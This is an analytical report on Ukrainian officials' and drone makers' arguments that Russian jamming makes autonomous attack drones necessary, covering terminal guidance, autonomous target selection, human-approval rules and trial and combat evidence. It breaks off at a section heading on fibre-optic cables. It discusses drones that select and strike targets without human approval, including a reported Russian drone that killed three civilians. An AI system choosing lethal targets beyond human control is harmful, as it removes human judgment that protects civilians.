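# Ukrainian officials' and drone makers' case for autonomous drones under electronic warfare

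## How jamming cuts off a drone pilot, and who argues for autonomy

Ukrainian officials and drone makers argue that Russian radio jamming has made it militarily necessary for drones to finish an attack without a pilot. Some, especially Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister from January to July 2026, go further and call for drones that find and strike targets on their own.

The argument is mostly about first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap and carry explosives. A pilot steers the drone into its target using live video from its camera. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. For that study, CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Ukrainian forces use small and medium FPV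 drones more than any other type, apart from Chinese consumer models.

A weapon that depends on radio is vulnerable to electronic warfare, the military use of radio signals. Against drones this mainly means jamming, which drowns out the drone's signals with stronger radio noise.

### Why the link fails close to the target

Two radio links connect the pilot and the drone. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries the camera picture back. The pilot needs both, because losing either one makes the drone hard to aim.

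A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses. The pilot's signal still arrives, but the receiver can no longer pick it out. Whether this happens depends on how strong the noise is compared with the signal at the drone's antenna, and that depends heavily on distance. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from the target and a jammer on the target transmits at the same power as the pilot. When the drone is 100 metres from impact, the jammer is a hundred times closer than the pilot, so its noise arrives about 10,000 times stronger. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real radios can recover a signal through a good deal of noise, but it explains why a drone can fly for several minutes without trouble and then lose the pilot's signal just before it hits.

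The command and video links fail in different ways. The antenna that receives commands is on the drone, so it gets closer to the jammer as the drone approaches a defended target. When that link fails, the pilot may still see a clear picture from a drone that no longer responds. The video receiver is on the pilot's side, so a jammer next to the target has to reach that far to disrupt the picture. But the picture can break up even without jamming, because the drone must come down low to hit a vehicle, and hills, trees and buildings then get between it and the pilot's antenna.

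Larger drones that fly long distances often rely on a third signal, from navigation satellites. This signal is easy to jam because it is very faint by the time it reaches the ground. An FPV pilot usually navigates by eye and can do without it.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who said in the summer of 2024 that Russian forces were placing jammers along the front line rather than near the target. Pilots were having trouble keeping a connection from launch. The jammer's position affects the argument for autonomy. When the link breaks in the last 300 metres, the pilot has already found the target, so software only has to complete the approach. That software would not be enough if the link broke at the front line, because the pilot might not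 have seen a target yet.

Drone makers counter jamming in three main ways. The first is to use better radios and antennas, which move the link to frequencies the jammers do not cover or make it strong enough to get through. The second is to replace radio with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight and carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Both methods let the pilot keep control until impact. The third is terminal guidance, also called last-mile guidance, which is software meant for when the pilot has lost control. It steers the drone through the last stretch of an attack to a target a person has chosen.

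### Three steps of autonomy

CSIS found that Ukraine has no definition of "autonomous" in law or policy. Ukrainian sources often use the word for any unmanned machine, or for one that can navigate or aim with some help from software. A minister who praises autonomous drones may therefore mean different things at different times. These meanings are easier to tell apart by following one attack, on a Russian supply truck driving along a road behind the front.

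In a piloted attack, the pilot flies the drone to the road, spots the truck, judges that it is military and steers into it. If it turns out to be a civilian van or an ambulance, the pilot can still pull away an instant before impact, but only if both links hold until then.

With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the road, finds the truck and marks it on the screen, and then software takes over. The Institute for the Study of War calls the method machine vision. Image-recognition algorithms store a picture of the target and keep the drone locked on to it, even if it moves. Ukrainian developers adopted the method in response to Russian jamming, and the institute dates Ukraine's and Russia's growing interest in it to at least mid-2023. The pilot chooses the specific truck, and marking it is the last decision the pilot can be sure will take effect.

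After marking a target, the pilot can call the drone off only while the radio link works. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can still override the automatic functions, but the software is meant for when the link fails, and then nobody can recall the drone. If the target is a truck a few hundred metres away, only seconds pass between marking it and the strike. That time grows with the distance at which the pilot can mark a target.

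The third possibility is autonomous target selection. An operator sends the drone to a stretch of road to look for, say, military trucks. The drone's software classifies what the camera picks up, and the drone attacks a vehicle that fits. If nobody has to approve the strike, the last human decision comes at or before launch and concerns only an area and a class of object. This is full autonomy, in which the drone operates from launch to strike with no human decision about the particular target. It also fits the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which CSIS uses: a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Terminal guidance to a marked truck falls outside that definition because a person selected the truck.

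In a halfway arrangement, the drone finds the truck by itself, sends back a picture and waits for a person to approve the strike. Militaries call this requirement for human approval keeping a human in the loop. It needs a working link when the drone finds a target, deep in the area where jamming is likely. The argument from jamming therefore applies differently to the two kinds of automation. Terminal guidance can work without the link and still let a person choose the target, whereas a drone that selects its own targets can work without the link only if no one has to approve the strike.

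Reports of drones that choose their own targets date back to at least the spring of 2025. The Institute for the Study of War relayed accounts of a Russian drone, flown in groups of two to six, that detected, classified and selected targets and could strike without an operator's authorisation. In May 2025 Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital transformation minister, announced a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets autonomously. Both systems were still being tested on the battlefield, and the institute said it was unclear how autonomous either was. Shortly before, CSIS had found that people in the Ukrainian forces still made the decisions to strike, although the long-term aim was to automate as much of everything else as possible.

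According to CSIS, Russia has far more soldiers, and the Ukrainian military's central objective is to replace its own people in direct combat with machines. Autonomy would serve that aim even without jamming.

### The officials

Fedorov is the most prominent advocate and has held the most posts. He ran the Ministry of Digital Transformation for more than six years. The ministry originally worked on putting government services online, then took on military technology after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Its team launched the Army of Drones programme, sought investment in defence companies and supported work on long-range strike systems, naval drones and ground robots, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New Defense Minister Is the Mind Behind the Country’s Digital Transformation*. By October 2025, when he spoke to Resilience Media for *An Exclusive Interview with Mykhailo Fedorov on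 Ukraine’s AI War Room* (2025), he was also first deputy prime minister. He became defence minister in mid-January 2026.

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov as defense minister in July 2026, after six months in the job, in a reshuffle that began with the prime minister's resignation. Zelenskyy gave no public reason at the time. *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Kyiv political analyst on alleged friction with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and on resistance to Fedorov's plans for reforming the military. Serhii Sternenko, who had advised Fedorov at the ministry, left at the same time and complained that he would now have less chance to improve the army's position with drones. The day after Fedorov's farewell post, *Dismissed Defense Minister Fedorov Accuses Syrsky of Blocking Reforms and Dividing Ukraine*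 (Kostezh and Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported his claim that others had blocked his reforms. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the quarrel was about autonomous weapons.

Parliament appointed Yevhen Khmara as his successor in the second half of August, with 312 votes. Khmara joined the Alpha special operations centre of Ukraine's Security Service in 2011, took command of it in 2023, and fought in the Kyiv region, on the Donetsk front and in the operation to retake Snake Island, according to UNITED24 Media's *Who Is Yevhen Khmara, Ukraine’s New Defense Minister*.

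Much of the official promotion of drone autonomy comes from Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, which Resilience Media's *Inside Ukraine’s plans to become a global military data hub* dates to 2023. Brave1 funds, tests and advertises new weapons, and its leaders, including Andrii Hrytseniuk, its chief executive in 2025, speak publicly for the companies it supports. Fedorov announced Brave1's mothership in May 2025. At the Brave1 Dataroom, a joint project of the Defence Ministry and the American data-analysis company Palantir, Ukrainian firms can train AI models on real combat data. One use is software that detects Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine. The Defence Ministry also has its own AI centre, so the official case comes from more than one institution.

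### The sellers

Fedorov has had a business interest in the field since 1 September 2026, when he and Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, announced that Karp would back a new defence company (Defense News, *Ousted Ukrainian defense chief lands Palantir CEO as first investor*, 2026). Fedorov was also planning an investment fund and advising the Italian defence ministry. Lunden (2026), in *Out of the Ministry and into the VC hotseat*, described him as switching from buyer to seller, and noted that he had recently had access to restricted information in a country still at war. She also called him a close ally of Palantir while he was in government. Gonzalez (2026), in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm*, wrote that the arrangement could alienate Ukraine's European backers.

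The company's name, Mission Defense Partners, became public in November. Fedorov owns it with Pavlo Yelizarov, who founded the National Guard drone unit Lasar's Group and was a deputy commander of the air force until this summer, and a third partner whose name the founders have not disclosed. InternetUA's *Mission Defense Partners хоче збивати «шахеди» ракетою за $25 тисяч* (2026) reported that the business is based on an existing factory, which employs about a thousand people and used to supply drones to Lasar's Group, and that talks with Palantir and others had not yet produced a signed agreement.

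The company's main product is to be a cheap missile against Shahed-type drones. It has also shown an interceptor drone, built to destroy other drones in the air, and plans to work on AI and drone guidance, according to Militarnyi's *Former Defense Minister Fedorov and Lasar's Group Founder Launch Company* (2026). Fedorov's commercial interest therefore overlaps only partly with the case for autonomous attack drones. He was also announcing AI-guided drones in February 2024, before the company existed. But from September 2026 onwards he speaks as an owner, and soldiers from Lasar's Group, the unit his partner founded, are to test the company's products.

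Manufacturers have a plainer interest in autonomy, because they sell it. Much of their business is in add-on modules, each a small chip with software and sometimes a camera, which other companies build into their drones. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of that year's output, so module suppliers still had nearly the whole market to win. The best-known supplier is The Fourth Law, which makes autonomy software. Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded both it and Odd Systems, a maker of thermal cameras, in 2023. Stanislavova (2026) reported in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* that the two merged under The Fourth Law's name in December 2026. More than 200 drone manufacturers use their products, according to Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026).

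Investors have also backed autonomy. Swarmer, whose software coordinates groups of drones, bought the ground-robot maker Ratel Robotics in a deal worth up to $224 million, according to UNITED24 Media's *Combat-Proven Robotics Meet AI Swarm Tech in $224 Million Deal*. The article puts the number of companies in Ukraine's drone market at about 500. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Autonomy Developer Occam Raises €3.8 Million* (2026) reported in September that the British-Ukrainian firm Occam Industries had raised €3.8 million for autonomous control software.

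Officials and drone makers are also close to each other. Odessa Journal's *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems launch Ukraine’s first sensor factory* reports that Oleksandr Bornyakov, then acting minister of digital transformation, announced the launch of the camera and thermal-imaging sensor factory by Azhnyuk's companies after a forum called Autonomy and Sovereignty.

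## The case made by Ukrainian officials and drone makers

Bornyakov made the jamming argument well before he announced the sensor factory. In June 2024, as deputy minister of digital transformation, he spoke at a NATO-Ukraine forum in Kraków alongside Nataliia Kushnerska, then head of Brave1. Savage reported in *Ukraine developing loitering munitions, autonomous UAV technology*, for the defence publisher Janes, that Kushnerska called AI-enabled systems a pressing priority for Ukraine. Bornyakov said the military reason was that Russian tactical jammers tend to work within 500 to 1,000 metres of an objective, so the operator usually picks the target at about that distance and the drone covers the rest alone. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 18 to 36 seconds.

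### The argument from jamming

Put in steps, the argument is:

1. A pilot needs a radio link to steer an FPV drone into its target.
2. Russian jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres.
3. A drone that loses its pilot there usually misses, and the attack fails.
4. Software on the drone can steer it to a target the pilot has already marked, without any link.
5. Therefore software must finish the attack.

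When Russia attacked the Kharkiv region in May 2024, its jamming blacked out the video from Ukrainian reconnaissance drones along the whole front there, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA interviewed Fedir Martynov, who ran the innovation hub of TAF Drones, a company then making 40,000 drones a month. "AI-driven drones will make electronic warfare helpless in the future," he said. This was still a goal, and he said the main obstacle was a shortage of battlefield footage for training the software to tell one object from another.

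Fedorov, then digital transformation minister, told Reuters on 2 December 2024 that Ukraine was developing drones that could target autonomously even under heavy jamming, according to the summary of the interview in *Ukraine to Deploy Drone Swarms and Thousands of Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Litnarovych and Frolova, 2024). "Target" could mean staying locked on a marked vehicle or finding one. He was clearer at a technology conference in Lviv in September 2025, in remarks published that October in *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* (Macaulay, 2025). He said the work at that moment was to make sure that a drone could still reach its target "when we have no connection", and he wanted machine vision on "100%" of frontline drones.

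The first four steps show that software would help, but it would be necessary only if every other remedy fell short. Fedorov did not claim that. In the same interview he called fibre-optic drones a major focus and ranked them second among his priorities, after defence against Russian guided bombs. Russia had been quicker to build fibre-optic drones in large numbers, and he would not disclose Ukraine's progress. His position is easier to defend as the claim that Ukraine flies so many drones that it needs every remedy it can get, and that it can add software to nearly all of them.

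The argument also supports autonomy only for terminal guidance, because its fourth step assumes that a pilot has marked the target. It supports more autonomy than that only where the link fails before anyone has seen a target.

Fedorov, by then defence minister, made something like this longer argument in a June 2026 interview with the Ukrainian television news programme TSN. According to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*, he said that Russia had no good defence yet against Ukraine's mid-range strikes but would find one, and that Ukraine would then need drones able to operate autonomously. Many targets at that range do not move, however. A person can choose a fuel depot from a satellite picture and give the drone its location before launch, so the person has still chosen the target even if the drone later loses radio contact. The drone has to choose only when the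 target moves or nobody knows where it is, such as an air defence vehicle that changes position every night. The longer argument therefore supports full autonomy for drones attacking mobile targets beyond the reach of a dependable link, which are a much smaller category than frontline drones in general.

### Pilots, soldiers and speed

Other arguments do not depend on Russian jamming. In RBC-Ukraine's *Drones on the battlefield should be controlled from any city* (2025), an interview recorded on 11 July, Fedorov said that Russia had created a unit called Rubicon to hunt Ukrainian drone operators. He argued that Ukraine had to get its operators off the battlefield.

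His first remedy was remote piloting, in which an operator in any Ukrainian city would fly a drone at the front. Full autonomy would come later. But this makes a drone more dependent on communications, because the signal has to travel from a city such as Lviv to the front and then cross the last jammed stretch. The danger to pilots is an argument for autonomy only when combined with jamming. Even then, terminal guidance might be enough, since a pilot in Lviv could mark the target before the signal failed.

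Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is a better reason to make drones more autonomous. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press in April 2026 that AI was "about our survival" against a larger and better-resourced enemy (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). Fedorov wanted to raise Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, Kramer reported in *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile of May 2026. At that rate, Fedorov said, the invasion would slow and then halt. After his dismissal, he said in an interview that "robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible" because that preserves soldiers (Kramer, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026).

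Terminal guidance only partly eases the shortage of soldiers, because each drone still needs a pilot for most of its flight. If jamming spoils half of a pilot's attacks, software that rescues every spoiled attack can only double the number of targets the pilot hits. To hit more targets with the same number of people, each operator has to run several drones at once, which means the drones must do much of the searching. The operator could still approve each strike while the link held, but not once jamming cut it. The shortage and the jamming together therefore make a stronger case for full autonomy than either does alone.

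Tsvok also told Reuters in June 2026 that although Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions, AI systems could become faster than people, whose involvement would then slow things down. Reuters' *Ukraine's Defense AI Chief Predicts 'New Paradigm' of Warfare* (2026) quotes him asking "how do we keep up with making decisions that autonomous systems propose?", a question he did not answer.

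This matters most for interceptor drones. A few days earlier, Fedorov had announced that one had destroyed a Shahed in the Kharkiv region with 95% of the process automated, from launch to impact. The title of Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) refers to the part left to the human. The argument from speed extends to full autonomy, since even a one-click approval takes time. It is much weaker for a drone hunting trucks, because waiting a few seconds for approval would seldom lose the target.

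### Russia's drones and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Fedorov also cites competition with Russia. Speaking about drone technology in general, he told RBC-Ukraine in July 2025 that if Ukraine stopped even for a day or a week, "we risk falling behind Russia for good". In August 2026, Ukrainian investigators believed they could prove that Russia was letting AI choose a drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting. One of the drones they examined had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), published by Semafor, reports that it carried an Nvidia minicomputer that is not on sale in Russia but is available from resellers.

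If Russia has such drones, Ukraine needs a way to stop them. An interceptor might do that, but a Ukrainian attack drone that picks its own targets would not. The arms-race argument supports autonomous attack drones only if they give Russia a battlefield advantage that Ukraine cannot match by other means. Ukraine has also at times presented itself as ahead of Russia. In the interview that Macaulay published, Fedorov thought Ukraine had become "even more successful than Russia" at making equivalents of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone. Some of the Ukrainian versions he discussed have AI that can find and strike equipment.

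He also argued for autonomous weapons as a deterrent, telling Kramer in May 2026: "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons. Countries that possess them will be protected." He said only such weapons could give the world security.

Unlike the argument from jamming, this one is about autonomous weapons as such. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, because those deter by threatening intolerable damage. The drones Fedorov has in mind are cheap, and each can destroy a vehicle or kill a few soldiers. They would have to deter by convincing an attacker that an invasion would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Having enough effective drones would then protect a country, and autonomy would matter to the extent that it provides them.

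According to Fedorov, drones were causing about 95% of Russian casualties along the front in July 2026. Most of those drones presumably had a pilot, and Russia was still fighting. His prediction to Kramer about deterrence could still be right, because preventing a future war may be easier than ending one under way, but there is no case yet of autonomous weapons deterring anyone.

His own government had described the same prospect as a danger. In *Ukraine's submission in connection with resolution 79/239*, sent to the United Nations in 2025, the government said that one of the top risks of military AI was a new arms race leading to fully autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. It also warned that rushing immature AI into weapons could increase civilian casualties, especially if the software was bad at identifying targets.

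### How the claims grew

Officials were talking about drones that find their own targets as early as 2024. At the Kraków forum, Bornyakov described drones with acoustic sensors that could detect and attack particular people or vehicles by their sound, including two types of Russian tank. He said one had killed a war criminal by homing in on his voice. A person had presumably chosen that target and the drone only had to find him, but a drone that listens for any T-72 tank has a larger part in choosing what it attacks.

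Fedorov's timetable has changed. In July 2025, two months after announcing the Brave1 mothership, he told RBC-Ukraine that full autonomy was "probably a matter of years", after drones had become able to strike under jamming, reach set points without a connection and work in swarms. The mothership was still being tested, so he presumably meant general use. At the Lviv conference that autumn he said "automated missions" would come next. The video behind him on stage went further, with a promise of a "fully automated frontline" held by robots.

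By spring 2026 senior officials were asking for different things. Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026) reports that Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the President's Office, called in April for drones that could identify targets and manoeuvre independently. In the same month Tsvok told the Associated Press, "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield." He expected tightly integrated systems to be able to secure front lines within three to five years.

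Fedorov made his plainest call for autonomous target selection in a June interview with TSN, saying that in the next step "cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them". Eleven months earlier, he had described this as years away. He gave no date in June, so the two statements do not strictly conflict, but he now treated it as the next priority. At the end of July, about two weeks after losing his post, he told Kramer that Ukraine had tested a drone that chose its targets with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on occupied Crimea. The drone was not yet being mass-produced. He said he might work on that weapon if he went into business, along with humanoid combat robots and very cheap missiles.

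In late September, when he already had a company, Fedorov launched what he called an "Army of Robots". *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) described its purpose as putting machines into the deadliest battlefield roles. The goals were to have a humanoid robot in combat within six months and to capture a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (YAC News, 2026). *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reported the call along with Fedorov's figure for drones' share of battlefield strikes.

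Despite the name, the two goals of the "Army of Robots" require less autonomy than the drones he described to TSN. Soldiers could meet both with remote-controlled machines. In April Zelenskyy had already spoken of a successful attack without any human soldiers present, when Ukraine's ground robots were mostly hauling supplies and evacuating the wounded. The "Army of Robots" supports the argument about saving soldiers, but it supports full autonomy only if jamming cuts off the robots' operators too.

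Some of the people who would command these weapons disagree with him. Kramer reported in May that some commanders thought a rapid move to unmanned battle ignored the reality of the trenches, although frontline brigades had generally welcomed new technology. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned in September about losing control over military AI, according to Channel 24's *Автономність без контролю* (2026).

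### Who decides on a strike

Alongside all this, officials say that a person decides on each strike. It is surprisingly hard to find where anyone has written that down.

In June 2024 the Ministry of Digital Transformation published a white paper on regulating AI, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні*. Fedorov, then the minister, stated in the introduction that the proposed rules would not cover the military, according to Mezha's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation presented the White Paper* (2024). The foreword states that "the defence sector remains unregulated" and that Ukraine should not limit AI products that help it fight.

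In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukraine had no formal strategy, law or regulation on autonomous drones, only a white paper without legal force. There was, however, a shared view that a human must be able to step in and stop a strike. Drones that could find and attack a target already existed, but the Ukrainians did not let them operate fully autonomously because they still made too many mistakes. This practical objection would weaken as the software improved.

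The most detailed text is *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2025), a booklet for Ukraine's forces by the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Under the guidelines, humans must keep meaningful control of attacks with autonomous systems, both in choosing the target and at the moment of engagement. The pre-launch checklist leaves the final decision to the operator.

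The argument from jamming conflicts with a provision in the guidelines that an autonomous system should switch automatically to a safe mode if it loses communication, which could mean returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. A drone that did this could not make the attacks Fedorov wants it to make without a link. The provision mostly does not cover terminal guidance, because the guidelines define an autonomous system as one that can also detect, identify and select targets. But under another provision, which covers every unmanned system, crews should follow the situation in real time so that they can suspend a strike if it endangers civilians too much, and they cannot do that once they have lost video.

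The guidelines are only a recommendation to soldiers and commanders. Their opening provisions list the lack of clear regulations for Ukraine's armed forces as a risk.

In March 2026, Ukraine's military announced that it had approved a Concept of the Use of AI in the Armed Forces. dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI* describes new units for testing AI in combat and gives examples of machine vision, but mentions no rule about who approves a strike.

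Two articles from August 2026 nevertheless describe a ban. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that current Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Ukraine officially fields no systems that select and engage targets without a human, and prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception. Neither article cites a document for the ban.

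The wording in Small Wars Journal is probably a garbled version of the requirement that a person verify the target, because taken literally it would ban terminal guidance, which the ministry buys and promotes. The two statements in UNITED24 Media could both be true if the ministry has an internal instruction and the state has no published policy. The available evidence suggests that officials declare human approval as a principle and that Ukrainian forces generally follow it. No public, binding text appears to require human approval, so a minister has considerable freedom to change the principle.

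Khmara has not done so publicly. Early in his time as defence minister, he said he wanted to go from four tested designs for interceptor drones to thousands of aircraft, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Has 4 Drone Killers for Jet-Powered Shaheds*. His ministry addressed autonomy in September, after it and Brave1 had tested guidance modules from seven companies. The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the reports to 8 September.

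In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year and that it wanted to spread the technology as widely as possible. It also said that it followed ethical principles for military AI, without naming a document, and that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". The ministry used the phrase "fully autonomous mode" for the last part of the attack, after the drone has locked on to a vehicle and the pilot has let go of the controls. Unlike Fedorov, it did not call for drones that search for targets.

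The ministry did not specify when the human has to make the decision. A pilot who confirms a vehicle from 500 metres away clearly makes it, but an officer who sends a drone to search a stretch of road for military trucks could also claim to have made it when the drone launched.

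## Does jamming make autonomy necessary? Evidence from trials and combat

The case for autonomy under jamming depends on software hitting targets that pilots miss. CSIS estimated in the first half of 2025 that the share of drones that hit their targets rose from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent with autonomous navigation. CSIS uses that term for software that takes over the flying, including the final approach.

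If a drone hits with probability p, a unit needs an average of 1/p drones per hit. That means five to ten drones at a hit rate of 10 to 20 percent, and fewer than one and a half at 70 to 80 percent. These figures roughly agree with CSIS's count of one or two drones per target with the software instead of eight or nine. CSIS also says strikes with the software are three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only if piloted drones hit about 20 percent of the time. If piloted drones hit 10 percent of the time, strikes with the software are seven or eight times more likely to succeed.

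These are estimates from a study that draws on dozens of interviews, many with people who buy or sell the technology. The standard for a hit is also loose. CSIS notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

The estimate also does not isolate the effect of jamming. CSIS attributes the gain partly to the software working without a stable link and partly to its compensating for unskilled operators, who can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. The software would therefore help poor pilots even if there were no Russian jamming, and better training or recruitment of pilots could also raise the hit rate.

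### The September 2026 trial

The Defence Ministry and Brave1 had a chance to produce firmer numbers in September 2026, when seven companies brought their guidance modules to a joint trial. The ministry called it the first large-scale test of the technology under a single scenario. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies scored the two hits in three attempts needed to pass and were recommended for procurement.

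Passing once is weak evidence that a drone is reliable. A drone that hits with probability p on each attempt scores at least two hits in three attempts, enough to pass, with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.5, a drone that misses half the time has a 50% chance of passing.

Six passes out of seven are better evidence about the group. The table assumes that all seven systems were equally good and that one attempt did not affect the next.

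| True hit rate | Chance that one company passes | Chance that at least six of seven pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 23% |
| 70% | 78% | 53% |
| 80% | 90% | 84% |

So the typical system probably hit its target well over half the time in this scenario, which is compatible with CSIS's 70 to 80 percent.

Neither the ministry nor LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* mentions any jamming during the trial. Jamming may not matter much over the last 500 metres, since the drone no longer needs the control link, but the pilot needs the link to bring the drone within that range. If a jammer reaches 1,000 metres, the longest reach Bornyakov mentioned, a drone that can lock on only from 500 metres would lose the link before it could lock on.

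The two accounts also report no results for pilots flying the same course by hand, so they do not show how much the software added.

The ministry's claim that AI-guided hits have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year is even harder to interpret. The ministry published neither the starting number nor the current one, and it did not say how many drones military units had launched. If they launched ten times as many, hits would rise tenfold without any improvement in the software.

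### What soldiers and developers reported

Early combat experience with AI-guided drones was disappointing. In September 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* quoted Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the guidance developer Twist Robotics. He said they were first used on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest had fallen sharply by June. Another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and soldiers saw that the guidance did not work.

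The price helps explain why they gave up so quickly. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, told the outlet that a simple targeting system costs about $150 per drone. If a drone costs $500 without the system and hits one time in five, each hit costs $2,500. Adding software that raises the hit rate to 70 percent lowers the cost per hit to about $930, but if the rate rises only to 25 percent, each hit costs $2,600 and the unit would do better to buy more plain drones. Euromaidan Press reports that pilots often made that choice when attachments were expensive.

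By 2025 the complaints were mostly about moving targets and poor recognition. In May, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said the technology was still "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. It usually worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances. Quadcopters had trouble getting within range of a target and following a moving one, and their cameras could not recognise anything at 500 metres. The institute concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

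Soldiers said much the same in September. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanised Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that the technology handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that the software worked poorly around trees and could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found it most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see.

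Others in Volkov's brigade had more success with a different drone. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on warehouses near the occupied village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had stopped two piloted drones. The third attempt used a Bumblebee, made by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its pilot locked it on to a building and released the controls. The drone lost its signal as it descended but still hit the wall. This is the situation that advocates of terminal guidance describe, but a warehouse is an easy target to follow, and it was unclear whether the strike harmed any Russian soldiers.

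Even so, a captain in the brigade and other technicians told the newspaper that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Piloted drones were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

But the technology improved quickly. Early versions of a module made by the Ukrainian developer NORDA Dynamics could finish an attack from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 the range had grown to 2,000 metres. By the end of the year the company had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units, five times the number of AI-enhanced drones that Ukrainian forces began buying in 2024. The Times reporter watched one of NORDA's drones dive repeatedly at a moving car in daylight, with no trees or other traffic in the way.

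Reports from 2026 are more favourable. In March, Khartiia soldiers described using Bumblebees with or without a pilot, including under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) quotes praise for AI that picks out a target from a kilometre away, possibly before the pilot has seen it. The year before, the manufacturer had said that FPV cameras failed at half that distance.

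Axe (2026) goes furthest in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, arguing that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. He writes that FPV drones received it on a large scale from 2025 and fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Since spring, the middle-strike drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys within about 150 miles of the front. Euromaidan Press also reported a trial in the Donetsk region where all five launches of one middle-strike drone, the Bulava, hit despite camouflage and intense electronic warfare. The result is encouraging, but a drone that hits 55 percent of the time would also score five out of five in about one in 20 such trials.

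The criticisms from 2025 are therefore partly out of date, especially those about moving vehicles. But there is still no count of failures. Drone units and manufacturers have far more reason to publish videos of hits than of misses, and there appears to be no public comparison of hit rates under jamming with and without the software.

Some senior officers object more broadly to replacing infantry with machines. Kramer reported in July 2026 that seasoned generals had called Fedorov's ideas fanciful or naïve. When one of Fedorov's aides criticised an assault unit for its losses, the unit suggested that he try an assault himself. Even guidance software that worked perfectly might not settle this dispute. About half a dozen rank-and-file soldiers whom the newspaper interviewed backed Fedorov's push to reduce the number of people at the front.

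### Fibre-optic cables and better radios

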